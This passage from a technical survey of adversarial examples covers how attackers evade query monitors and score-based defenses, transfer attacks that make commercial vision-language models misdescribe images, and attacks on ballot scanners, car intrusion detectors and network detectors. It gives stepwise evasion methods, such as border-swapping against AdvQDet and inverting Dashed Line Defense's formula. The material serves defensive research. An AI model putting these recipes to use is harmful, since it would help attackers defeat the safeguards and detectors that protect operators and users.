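Chen and colleagues disguised queries more effectively with an autoencoder trained to change an image as much as possible while preserving its label. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections in 13,400 queries, or one every 138. This was their most effective attack, but it still used up nearly a hundred accounts for one adversarial image.

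Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024), in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, expect disguising queries to have this kind of drawback in general, because a transformation that hides a query also interferes with the changes the attack is testing. They argue that an attacker should tune the disguise and the attack together, since using default settings for each can make a defense look stronger than it is.

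### Learning what the monitor will accept

The attacker in Chen and colleagues' tests does not know the fingerprinting network's parameters, and the only feedback is whether an account is cancelled. Chen and colleagues calculated that even well-chosen queries would reveal at most about 5.6 bits of information per cancelled account, and expected that copying the network would take thousands of accounts.

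A monitor that rejects individual queries gives the attacker much more feedback. In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues published OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), an attack that exploits this feedback. As Lee and colleagues describe it, OARS first probes the monitor to learn how much two queries must differ for both to pass. It then modifies an existing attack so that its queries differ by that much. The attacker needs to see which queries the monitor rejects, but doesn't need to know how it computes similarity.

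*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2026 paper by Ali, Azad and colleagues from Birmingham City University, reports that OARS exposed weaknesses in four earlier monitors, including Blacklight and the one from 2019. Lee and colleagues tested two attacks with OARS against Blacklight on 20 ImageNet photographs. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of them and the Boundary Attack on 55%. The successful HopSkipJump attacks took about 23,000 queries on average, within the range Lee and colleagues report for undefended models. The successful Boundary Attacks took about 41,000, compared with 30,000 to 35,000 without a defense. On CIFAR-10, neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries.

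Tsingenopoulos and colleagues pointed out that OARS might fail if the service hid Blacklight's rejections, for example by returning a plausible but misleading answer. They thought an attacker might still find a way to detect this.

An attacker who knows how Blacklight works can evade it with much less probing. Lee and colleagues changed one randomly chosen pixel in every window by a full rounding step before submitting an image. This makes almost every hash differ from those of earlier queries, although most of the picture is unchanged. The attacker needs to know the window length and the size of the rounding step, which they say can be estimated by trial and error. When they altered the Boundary Attack's queries this way, the attack evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings.

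### A new border for every query

Several newer monitors were claimed to stop OARS completely. One of them, AdvQDet, computes fingerprints with CLIP, a widely used image encoder, fine-tuned so that an adversarial image gets nearly the same fingerprint as its original. When AdvQDet flags a query, it returns the stored prediction for the most similar earlier query. Its developers reported that it usually detected an attack by the third query.

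Ali and colleagues attacked AdvQDet by changing the part of the picture that they weren't trying to perturb:

1. Cut a square of 160 or 170 pixels from the middle of a 224×224 photograph.
2. For every query, paste the square into a different, unrelated photograph, so that each query has a new border.
3. Perturb the square with Square Attack, a method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the correct label's score. Ignore the answers to detected queries.
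4. After the first misclassification, continue until the wrong label has a comfortable lead.
5. Put the original border back and submit the finished image.

The square covers 51% to 58% of the picture, so nearly half of each query is new. Step 4 is necessary because restoring the border may change the model's output. A larger square makes the attack more likely to still work after the border is restored, but also easier to detect.

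The final image had to stay within an L-infinity budget, while the borders could differ completely from query to query. The attack succeeded on 39% of images at a budget of 0.05, 54% at 0.07, and 75.5% at 0.09. An attacker who kept to the smallest budget therefore failed more often against the monitored system.

Each of these figures combines up to 22 runs with different random starting points. Each run can last up to 700 iterations, so an image could take more than 15,000 queries. Ali and colleagues consider the restarts realistic because a service cannot store queries forever, so an attacker can stop after a detection and return once the history has expired. The attacker would have to guess how long that takes. The attacker also needs the model's scores for each class and must recognize when AdvQDet has returned a stored answer.

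Ali and colleagues then had the service randomly crop and resize each input before classifying it, which reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

### Hiding among harmless queries

The simplest way to exploit a monitor's limited memory is to fill it with other queries. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a version of Blacklight that remembered the last 50 queries. An attack had to fool an adversarially trained classifier without triggering an alarm. They used Square Attack and projected gradient descent, and had both submit their intermediate images to the monitored system. An attacker with the parameters needed for gradient descent could compute those images without submitting them.

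Without the monitor, both attacks fooled the classifier in all 100 trials. With it, projected gradient descent won 7 times and Square Attack 13 times, mostly because they happened to succeed within the first few rounds. Eykholt and colleagues then had the attacker submit unrelated images between rounds:

| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | Gradient descent wins | Square Attack wins |
|---|---|---|
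| 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 15 | 20 | 19 |
| 35 | 25 | 23 |

The paper reports that the success rate approaches 100% when the attacker uses more than 35 harmless rounds, but its table stops at 35. A sharp rise is plausible because the monitor can no longer find a match once the harmless images have pushed the previous attack query out of its memory. The last Square Attack entry is less certain than the others because its published wins and losses add up to 90 instead of 100.

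The attacker has to guess the length of the memory before starting. Sending too few harmless images leads to detection, while sending too many wastes time and money. A memory of 50 queries is also very short. Square Attack needed about 15 rounds on this classifier, so sending 50 harmless images after each round would bring the total to roughly 800 queries. With a memory of 10,000 queries, the same method would take about 150,000.

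Robust training and monitoring complemented each other in these tests. With an ordinary classifier and no harmless queries, gradient descent succeeded 41 times instead of 7, and Square Attack 24 times instead of 13. The robust classifier took more rounds to fool, so the monitor had more chances to detect the attack.

### Two replies from 2026

Catching attackers who spread their queries out requires a looser definition of similarity, which also flags more innocent users. Lee and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a two-stage monitor. The first stage resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely and adds secret randomness to the rounding. It groups similar queries but does not yet treat them as attacks.

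The second stage takes a group of at least 15 queries and tracks the probability that the classifier assigns to the first query's label across the group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. Lee and colleagues apply the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025. The service computes these probabilities anyway, so the method works even if users see only labels.

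On each of two datasets, the monitor detected all 100 attack sequences and raised no alarm on 300 harmless ones, which included random photographs, noisy copies of a single image and successive camera stills. Blacklight raised far more false alarms. However, the second stage relies on a classifier's probabilities not drifting in ordinary use, and they might drift when a camera films a sunset.

In a narrow adaptive test, Lee and colleagues ran OARS against only the first stage, on 20 images from each dataset, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. In their discussion, however, they say that OARS does succeed, but only by adding so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. On ImageNet, OARS used noise of up to about 18 brightness steps for HopSkipJump's queries, compared with 8 against Blacklight. This noise was added to the queries, so it does not by itself show how distorted a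 successful final image would be.

The evaluation did not include an attack designed against the second stage. An attacker might submit some queries out of order, or add similar images chosen to hide the drift. Whether either would work is an open question. The results therefore show that the monitor resists OARS better than Blacklight does, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies the whole system.

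*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) makes the answers misleading instead of monitoring queries. It is designed for services that return scores. Attacks such as Square Attack track the margin, which is the correct label's lead in score over its closest rival, and keep any change that reduces it. The defense alters the margin that users see without changing the label.

It divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If the true margin is $m$ and its interval starts at $b$, the service reports one of two values:

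$$b+h\tau+(1-h)(m-b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad b+h\tau-h(m-b).$$

The choice alternates over narrow bands of $m$. With the settings Fu and colleagues used, $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, a true margin of 5 appears as 0.3 and a true margin of 4 appears as 0.6. Moving from 5 to 4 is progress for the attacker, but the reported margin doubles, so an ordinary attack rejects the change.

The tests of the defense used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and Square Attack, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. The ordinary attack reduced one model's accuracy to 1.6% without the defense and 72.3% with it. The tests also included three adaptive versions of the attack. One periodically reverses direction, another accepts some apparent setbacks at random, and the third accepts fewer setbacks over time. With the defense, the lowest accuracy across all four versions was 60.9% on that model and 66.3% and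 81.4% on two others.

This is more adaptive testing than many defenses get, and it broke an earlier defense of the same type, cutting its accuracy on one model from 79.9% to 17.5%. But the version of the attack that produced the worst result for Dashed Line Defense is weak, since it left the first model at 58.1% accuracy even without any defense.

The formula also allows a stronger attack that none of the four versions uses. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can tell which of the two values the service has reported, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise, because within each interval the second value never exceeds $b+h\tau$ and the first never falls below it. With $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, a reported margin of 0.3 is below 1.8, so it must be the second value, and the true margin is $(1.8-0.3)/0.3=5$. If the attacker also sees precise scores, they can undo the defense for every query.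 The defense therefore depends on keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret, and an attacker might be able to estimate them from the pattern of jumps in the scores.

Dashed Line Defense has no effect on HopSkipJump or other attacks that use only labels.

### When the answer itself triggers a sanction

A content filter can expose an attacker even if nobody compares queries. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter will submit many versions that the filter recognizes, and each of these flagged queries may lead to a suspension. In Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, the cost of an attack is therefore

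$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger additional cost of a flagged one.

Searching near the decision boundary produces many flagged queries because about half of the points there lie on the side that the classifier flags. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by treating each photograph's original label as prohibited content. The table shows the median query counts needed to reach a median L2 distortion of 10 or an L-infinity distortion of 8/255. The RayS attack is designed for L-infinity.

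| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 |

Suppose an ordinary query costs $0.0015 and each flagged query costs the attacker a $2 account. HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries for L2 would then cost less than $3, but its 953 flagged queries would cost $1,906 in lost accounts.

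Attacks often need to find where the label changes on a line between the prohibited picture and a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues changed this search to reduce the number of flagged queries. With 1,000 positions to check, binary search takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. An attacker can instead start at the harmless end and move one position at a time until the filter flags a query. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged.

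The modified attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. For RayS, flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged ones rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Applying these factors to the counts in the table leaves the total number of queries close to the original 328. The modified RayS also evaded a commercial detector of sexual content with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

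HopSkipJump was much harder to improve because 93% of its queries check which side of the boundary a single point lies on, and the puzzle's method cannot make those checks safer. The modified version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400. At the prices above, it would save the attacker about $640 to $850 in accounts and add about $420 to $1,680 in query fees. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that such an attack pays off only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Eykholt and colleagues say that even the few hundred flagged queries that remain are enough to alert a defender.

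This trade would be much worse for the attacker if the service also compared queries with one another. The modified HopSkipJump would send at least 280,000 queries for one image, many of them nearly identical. If a similarity monitor detected the attack once every 51 queries, as Chen and colleagues' monitor did with undisguised attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacker would trigger about 5,500 detections to avoid a few hundred flagged queries.

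## Whether small-perturbation attacks are practical against deployed systems

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on models and defenses they had set up themselves. Against a deployed system, an attacker may know nothing about the model, or the altered input may have to pass through a printer or a car's internal network and still work afterward.

### Commercial models that read images

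Vision-language models take in pictures and text and answer in text. Their owners keep the parameters secret, so researchers usually attack them by transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe a picture as if it were a different one of the attacker's choosing. Their method, M-Attack, uses three public versions of the image encoder CLIP as surrogates:

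1. Crop a random part of the picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarge the crop to full size. Do the same with the target picture.
2. Have each surrogate turn both crops into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize an image's content.
3. Change the first picture slightly so that the embeddings become more alike, and keep every change within the budget.
4. Repeat 300 times with new crops.

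The cropping matters a great deal. When the researchers matched whole pictures, the surrogates' embeddings ended up closer together, but the perturbations fooled the commercial models least often because they had overfitted to the surrogates.

An attack counted as a success if a language model scored the commercial model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target above 0.3 for similarity. The table shows success rates on 100 pictures, with L-infinity budgets in brightness steps out of 255.

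| Budget | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.0 (Google) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The success criterion is loose. At a budget of 16, only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions matched every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture, and 54% matched at least half.

By contrast, Lorenz and colleagues' white-box attacks nearly always worked at a budget of 1, although they accepted any wrong label.

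A successor, M-Attack-V2, deals with a weakness in the original. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows that M-Attack's gradients from one step to the next are almost perpendicular, even when the two crops overlap heavily. CLIP's encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

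$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With unrelated errors, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.1 the bound is 19%, and it never falls below 10% however many crops the attacker uses. M-Attack-V2 also aims at a few pictures that resemble the target, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and has four surrogates. These are its results on newer models at a budget of 16:

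| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

Adding two surrogates raised success to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The test used only 100 pairs of pictures, so each rate could easily be off by several points. Two other tests of M-Attack-V2 in the same paper gave 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra.

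Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4o, but its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different language models as judges, so this comparison is rough.

Smaller perturbation budgets still reduce success considerably. At a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures against the three GPT-6 models and on 98% against xAI's Grok 4.7. At a budget of 4, no attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 20% of pictures against any GPT-6 model.

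Whether an attacker should use the larger budget depends on whether a person also reviews the pictures. Suppose a reviewer checks every picture and notices alterations as often as participants did in the human trial of this attack (27.4% at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16), regardless of whether the picture fools the model. Against Grok 4.7, 71% of pictures would get past both the model and the reviewer at a budget of 8, but only 58% would at 16, so the smaller budget works better. Against GPT-6 Astra, about 35% would get past both at either budget. If the reviewer noticed fewer alterations, the larger budget would become more attractive.

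Making one of these pictures takes no queries to the target, but it takes about 12,000 gradient calculations (300 steps × ten crops × four surrogates). The researchers ran the attack on ordinary gaming graphics cards.

Choosing surrogates for commercial models took some trial and error, though. One pair of CLIP encoders fooled Claude 3.7 70% of the time and another pair only 6%, while on GPT-4o the second pair did better, at 94% against 79%. Without feedback, an attacker could easily choose the wrong pair. But the attacker could test the pairs long beforehand on harmless images, without using the picture they eventually submit.

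The attackers in both studies knew neither the models' parameters nor the companies' defenses, and they did not try to evade any defenses. Neither study identifies a detector or query monitor that was running. Most of the pictures succeeded against the weaker models despite whatever checks the services ran. A query monitor would have had little evidence to use, because each attack submitted only one picture. A single-input detector such as Falcon might do better, but the main tests of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 do not include one.

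The models' answers may also reveal an attack. Li and colleagues found that when older attacks failed, the models often gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". For one attack, 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 75% of Gemini's were vague in this way. Answers from the reasoning model o3 sometimes mentioned strange visual artifacts in pictures made with M-Attack-V2 but still described the attacker's target, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A defender could search answers for such remarks, but this might also flag pictures that really are blurry.

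### Printed ballots

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product whose attackers would need an invisible change. Paper ballots come close to being an example. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that decides whether each bubble on a ballot is filled in. The attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside their candidate's name. If voters notice a mark there, the attack fails before anyone votes.

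This attacker knows the model's parameters. Kamal and colleagues consider that realistic because U.S. standards for voting equipment forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. But they trained the models themselves and did not attack any system used in elections.

Six election security experts examined printed examples and chose, by majority vote, a noise level they considered imperceptible for each type of attack. The researchers then printed 1,000 altered bubbles for each attack on an office laser printer and scanned them. The table shows each model's accuracy on the digital images, followed by its accuracy after printing and scanning. The models range from a simple linear classifier (SVM) to a large transformer (CaiT).

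| Model | L-infinity, 16/255 | L1, 20 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50% → 58% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 55% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50% → 71% | 0% → 95% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 99% |
| CaiT | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

ResNet-20 got every digital image wrong but nearly every printed one right. Printing made almost no difference to CaiT's results. Testing only digital files would have ranked the models in nearly the reverse of their order on printed images.

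An accuracy of 50% is also worse than it sounds, because this attacker wants blank bubbles to be misread. Half of the test bubbles were blank and half were filled, and Kamal and colleagues found that models commonly misread all the blank ones while reading the filled ones correctly.

The L1 attack held up best on three of the four models. It makes only a small total change to the image but can concentrate it in a few pixels, which may survive printing better than a faint change everywhere. However, attacks that changed a single pixel left accuracy at 96% or higher after printing. How faithfully the printer reproduced each kind of noise did not predict which attacks would work.

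The only defense was a second network that cleaned up every scan before classification, mainly to remove printing noise. It raised accuracy on unaltered printed bubbles from 94–97% to 97–99%. The attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the printer, scanner or cleanup network. An attacker who included those steps in the optimization might do much better against VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

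Changing an election would take many altered ballots. Suppose candidate B gets a share $p_b$ of the votes and leads candidate A by $\Delta$, both measured as shares of all ballots. On an altered ballot, a voter who skipped the race now counts for A. A vote for A still counts, and a vote for B looks like a vote for both candidates, which Kamal and colleagues assume officials discard. In a large election, A draws level when the share of altered ballots reaches

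$$\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta-p_b}.$$

If B has 49% and A has 47%, with 4% of voters skipping the race, that share is 3.8%. Assuming the noise works every time, the attacker would need to alter about 4,700 of 100,000 ballots to have a 95% chance of winning.

About 2,300 of those ballots would then show votes for both candidates, which an election office might well find suspicious. A hand count would also expose the fraud, because noise too faint for voters to notice leaves the altered bubbles looking blank and the voters' own marks readable.

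### Forged messages in a car

The control units in a car exchange short messages over a shared network, the CAN bus, which does not check who sent them. An attacker who controls one unit can send false sensor readings or commands. To catch such messages, intrusion detection systems predict or reconstruct normal traffic and flag messages that differ too much from it.

In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) altered malicious messages so that six automotive intrusion detectors would accept them. Their gray-box attacker has the detector's training data but does not know its design, which is almost the reverse of an attacker who knows the design but lacks the trained parameters. Their black-box attacker has neither the data nor the design, but can record traffic from a similar car. Both attackers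 train a surrogate detector and attack it.

The table shows detection rates for an attack that gradually moves one signal to a false value. Every case used the same attack algorithm and the same type of surrogate network, a long LSTM.

| Detector under attack | Unaltered attack | Surrogate trained on the same data | Surrogate trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long LSTM | 63% | 12% (white-box) | 48% |
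| Short LSTM | 63% | 36% | 48% |
| Short GRU | 62% | 39% | 49% |
| Long GRU | 62% | 37% | 48% |
| CANdito | 78% | 62% | 71% |
| FFNN | 43% | 24% | 27% |

The long LSTM caught 12% of attacks when the attacker had its parameters and 48% when the attacker had to train another long LSTM on separate data. Training on data from the defender's training set helped the attacker considerably, even when the attacker's model had a different design. Keeping both the model and its data secret therefore gave some protection here, more than in most of Carlini and Wagner's image experiments.

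The detectors were not very good to begin with. On this attack, about two-thirds of the long LSTM's alarms were false.

Evading the detector can also defeat the purpose of the attack. Longari and colleagues observed that the algorithms often changed the false signal so much that it closely resembled normal traffic. The detector accepted the message, but it no longer did what the attacker wanted. These detection rates therefore overstate how many useful attacks got through.

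The changes were also not always small. When the attacker sent random values, one white-box attack cut the long LSTM's detection rate from 84% to 58%, and it changed the most altered field in each message by an average of 13% of that field's range. Another algorithm cut the rate to 24%, but its average change was 76%.

Detection rose in some gray-box and black-box tests, possibly because, as Longari and colleagues suggest, a badly aimed perturbation can make an attack more conspicuous. But for one type of attack, detection by four of the detectors rose by 12 to 17 points even though the average perturbation rounded to zero. A change that small seems unlikely to cause such a jump, so a difference in the baseline measurement may explain part of it.

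### Network traffic

Detectors for computer networks often classify a connection by summary statistics such as its duration and the number and sizes of its packets. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested four such detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 statistics, but not those that depend mainly on how the victim's computer responds.

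Zaro limited each change on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical statistic, and a budget of 0.5 lets them multiply it by about five. Zaro treats the larger budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. Neither budget is small by the standards of image perturbations. Nobody looks at these statistics, so the limit reflects how much the attacker can change them without ruining the attack.

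| Budget and attack | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, transferred from a surrogate | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.2, white-box gradients | – | – | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.2, queries | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5, transferred from a surrogate | 100% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| 0.5, white-box gradients | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.5, queries | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

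The cells show detection rates. The first two detectors combine many decision trees and have no gradients. The other two are neural networks.

At the realistic budget, none of these attacks gets past any detector very often. The query attack was the strongest. It uses less information than the white-box attack, but probably did better because the white-box attack took only ten steps. The query attack needs at most about 170 queries per connection, but the attacker must see the detector's score after each one, and a network's owner has no reason to reveal it.

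For the tree-based detectors, Zaro also used an exact solver to search for any combination of changes that would evade detection. The solver proved that no such combination existed within a budget of 0.2 for at least 99.8% of the tested attacks. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely on statistics the attacker cannot alter, but did not check this.

In 74% to 93% of cases, the altered statistics were also impossible because they broke a basic rule, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing eight such rules made no significant difference to the query attack at a budget of 0.5. But even statistics that obey the rules may not correspond to any real sequence of packets, so some of the successful attacks might be impossible to carry out with real traffic.

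An attacker who can switch to a technique the detector has not trained on has little reason to compute perturbations, because switching would help much more. Zaro retrained the detectors with one attack family left out at a time, then tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76% for the random forest, 40% for XGBoost, 26% for the 1D-CNN and 23% for the FT-Transformer. XGBoost caught at least 99.7% of known attacks perturbed within a budget of 0.2, but only 4% of password-guessing attacks when it had not trained on any.

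### What attackers do outside the laboratory

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues from industry case studies that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given defenses against adversarial examples low priority. In one case, attackers made phishing pages that imitated a company's website, and avoided a detector that compares the look of pages by making changes such as cropping or blurring the company's logo. These changes are visible and require no knowledge of the detector's parameters. The page can differ noticeably from the original as long as the victim accepts it as genuine.

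Gilmer and colleagues predicted this kind of behavior five years earlier, and this section's estimates of what attacks require also fit their prediction. The attacker in the ballot study has to take over a printer, and the attacker in the automotive study must already control part of the car. Someone with that much access often has easier ways to do damage.

The lack of known cases is limited evidence that these attacks aren't happening, because a successful small perturbation is hard to notice. Suppose each successful attack has a 2% chance of being discovered and publicly reported. After 100 attacks, there would still be a 13% chance of no reports. After 1,000, that chance would be practically zero. The absence of reports is therefore evidence against widespread use, but only weak evidence against a few careful attacks on valuable targets.

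Failed attempts should be easier to find than successful ones, because an attacker who relies on transfer will often submit images that a filter flags, and the operator can check those images for adversarial noise. At a budget of 8, about half of the M-Attack-V2 images aimed at a GPT-6 model would fail. An operator who searched flagged images for this noise and found none would have much better evidence that no one was attempting these attacks than one who only knew of no successful attacks.

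### The cost of expertise

Attackers may also avoid small perturbations because adapting an attack to a defense takes skill. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had to study thirteen defenses one by one. But others can reuse an attack once it exists. Li and colleagues published their code and finished adversarial images, so repeating M-Attack takes much less skill than inventing it. Computing power is not a serious obstacle. All of Zaro's main experiments, including training the detectors five times, took 76 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

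Reuse does not help against a defense that nobody has studied yet, but AI systems might. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can break published defenses against adversarial examples without human help. Some of the defenses are rewritten as clean exercises, and the others are in researchers' original code. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defenses in original code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defenses in original code.

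Those scores are for models from early 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at programming, so current agents would probably score higher. Even an agent with the old scores could help an attacker who can choose among targets. If an agent breaks one defense in five, it has a 20% chance against any particular defense, but an 89% chance of at least one success against ten targets that use different defenses.

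An agent can supply some of the expertise an attack needs, such as training surrogates and rewriting a loss function, but it cannot find a perturbation below a model's minimum distortion or make a faint pattern survive a printer that erases it. It would most reduce the work of attacking defenses that are weak but have so far escaped a serious attack because nobody thought one was worth the effort.
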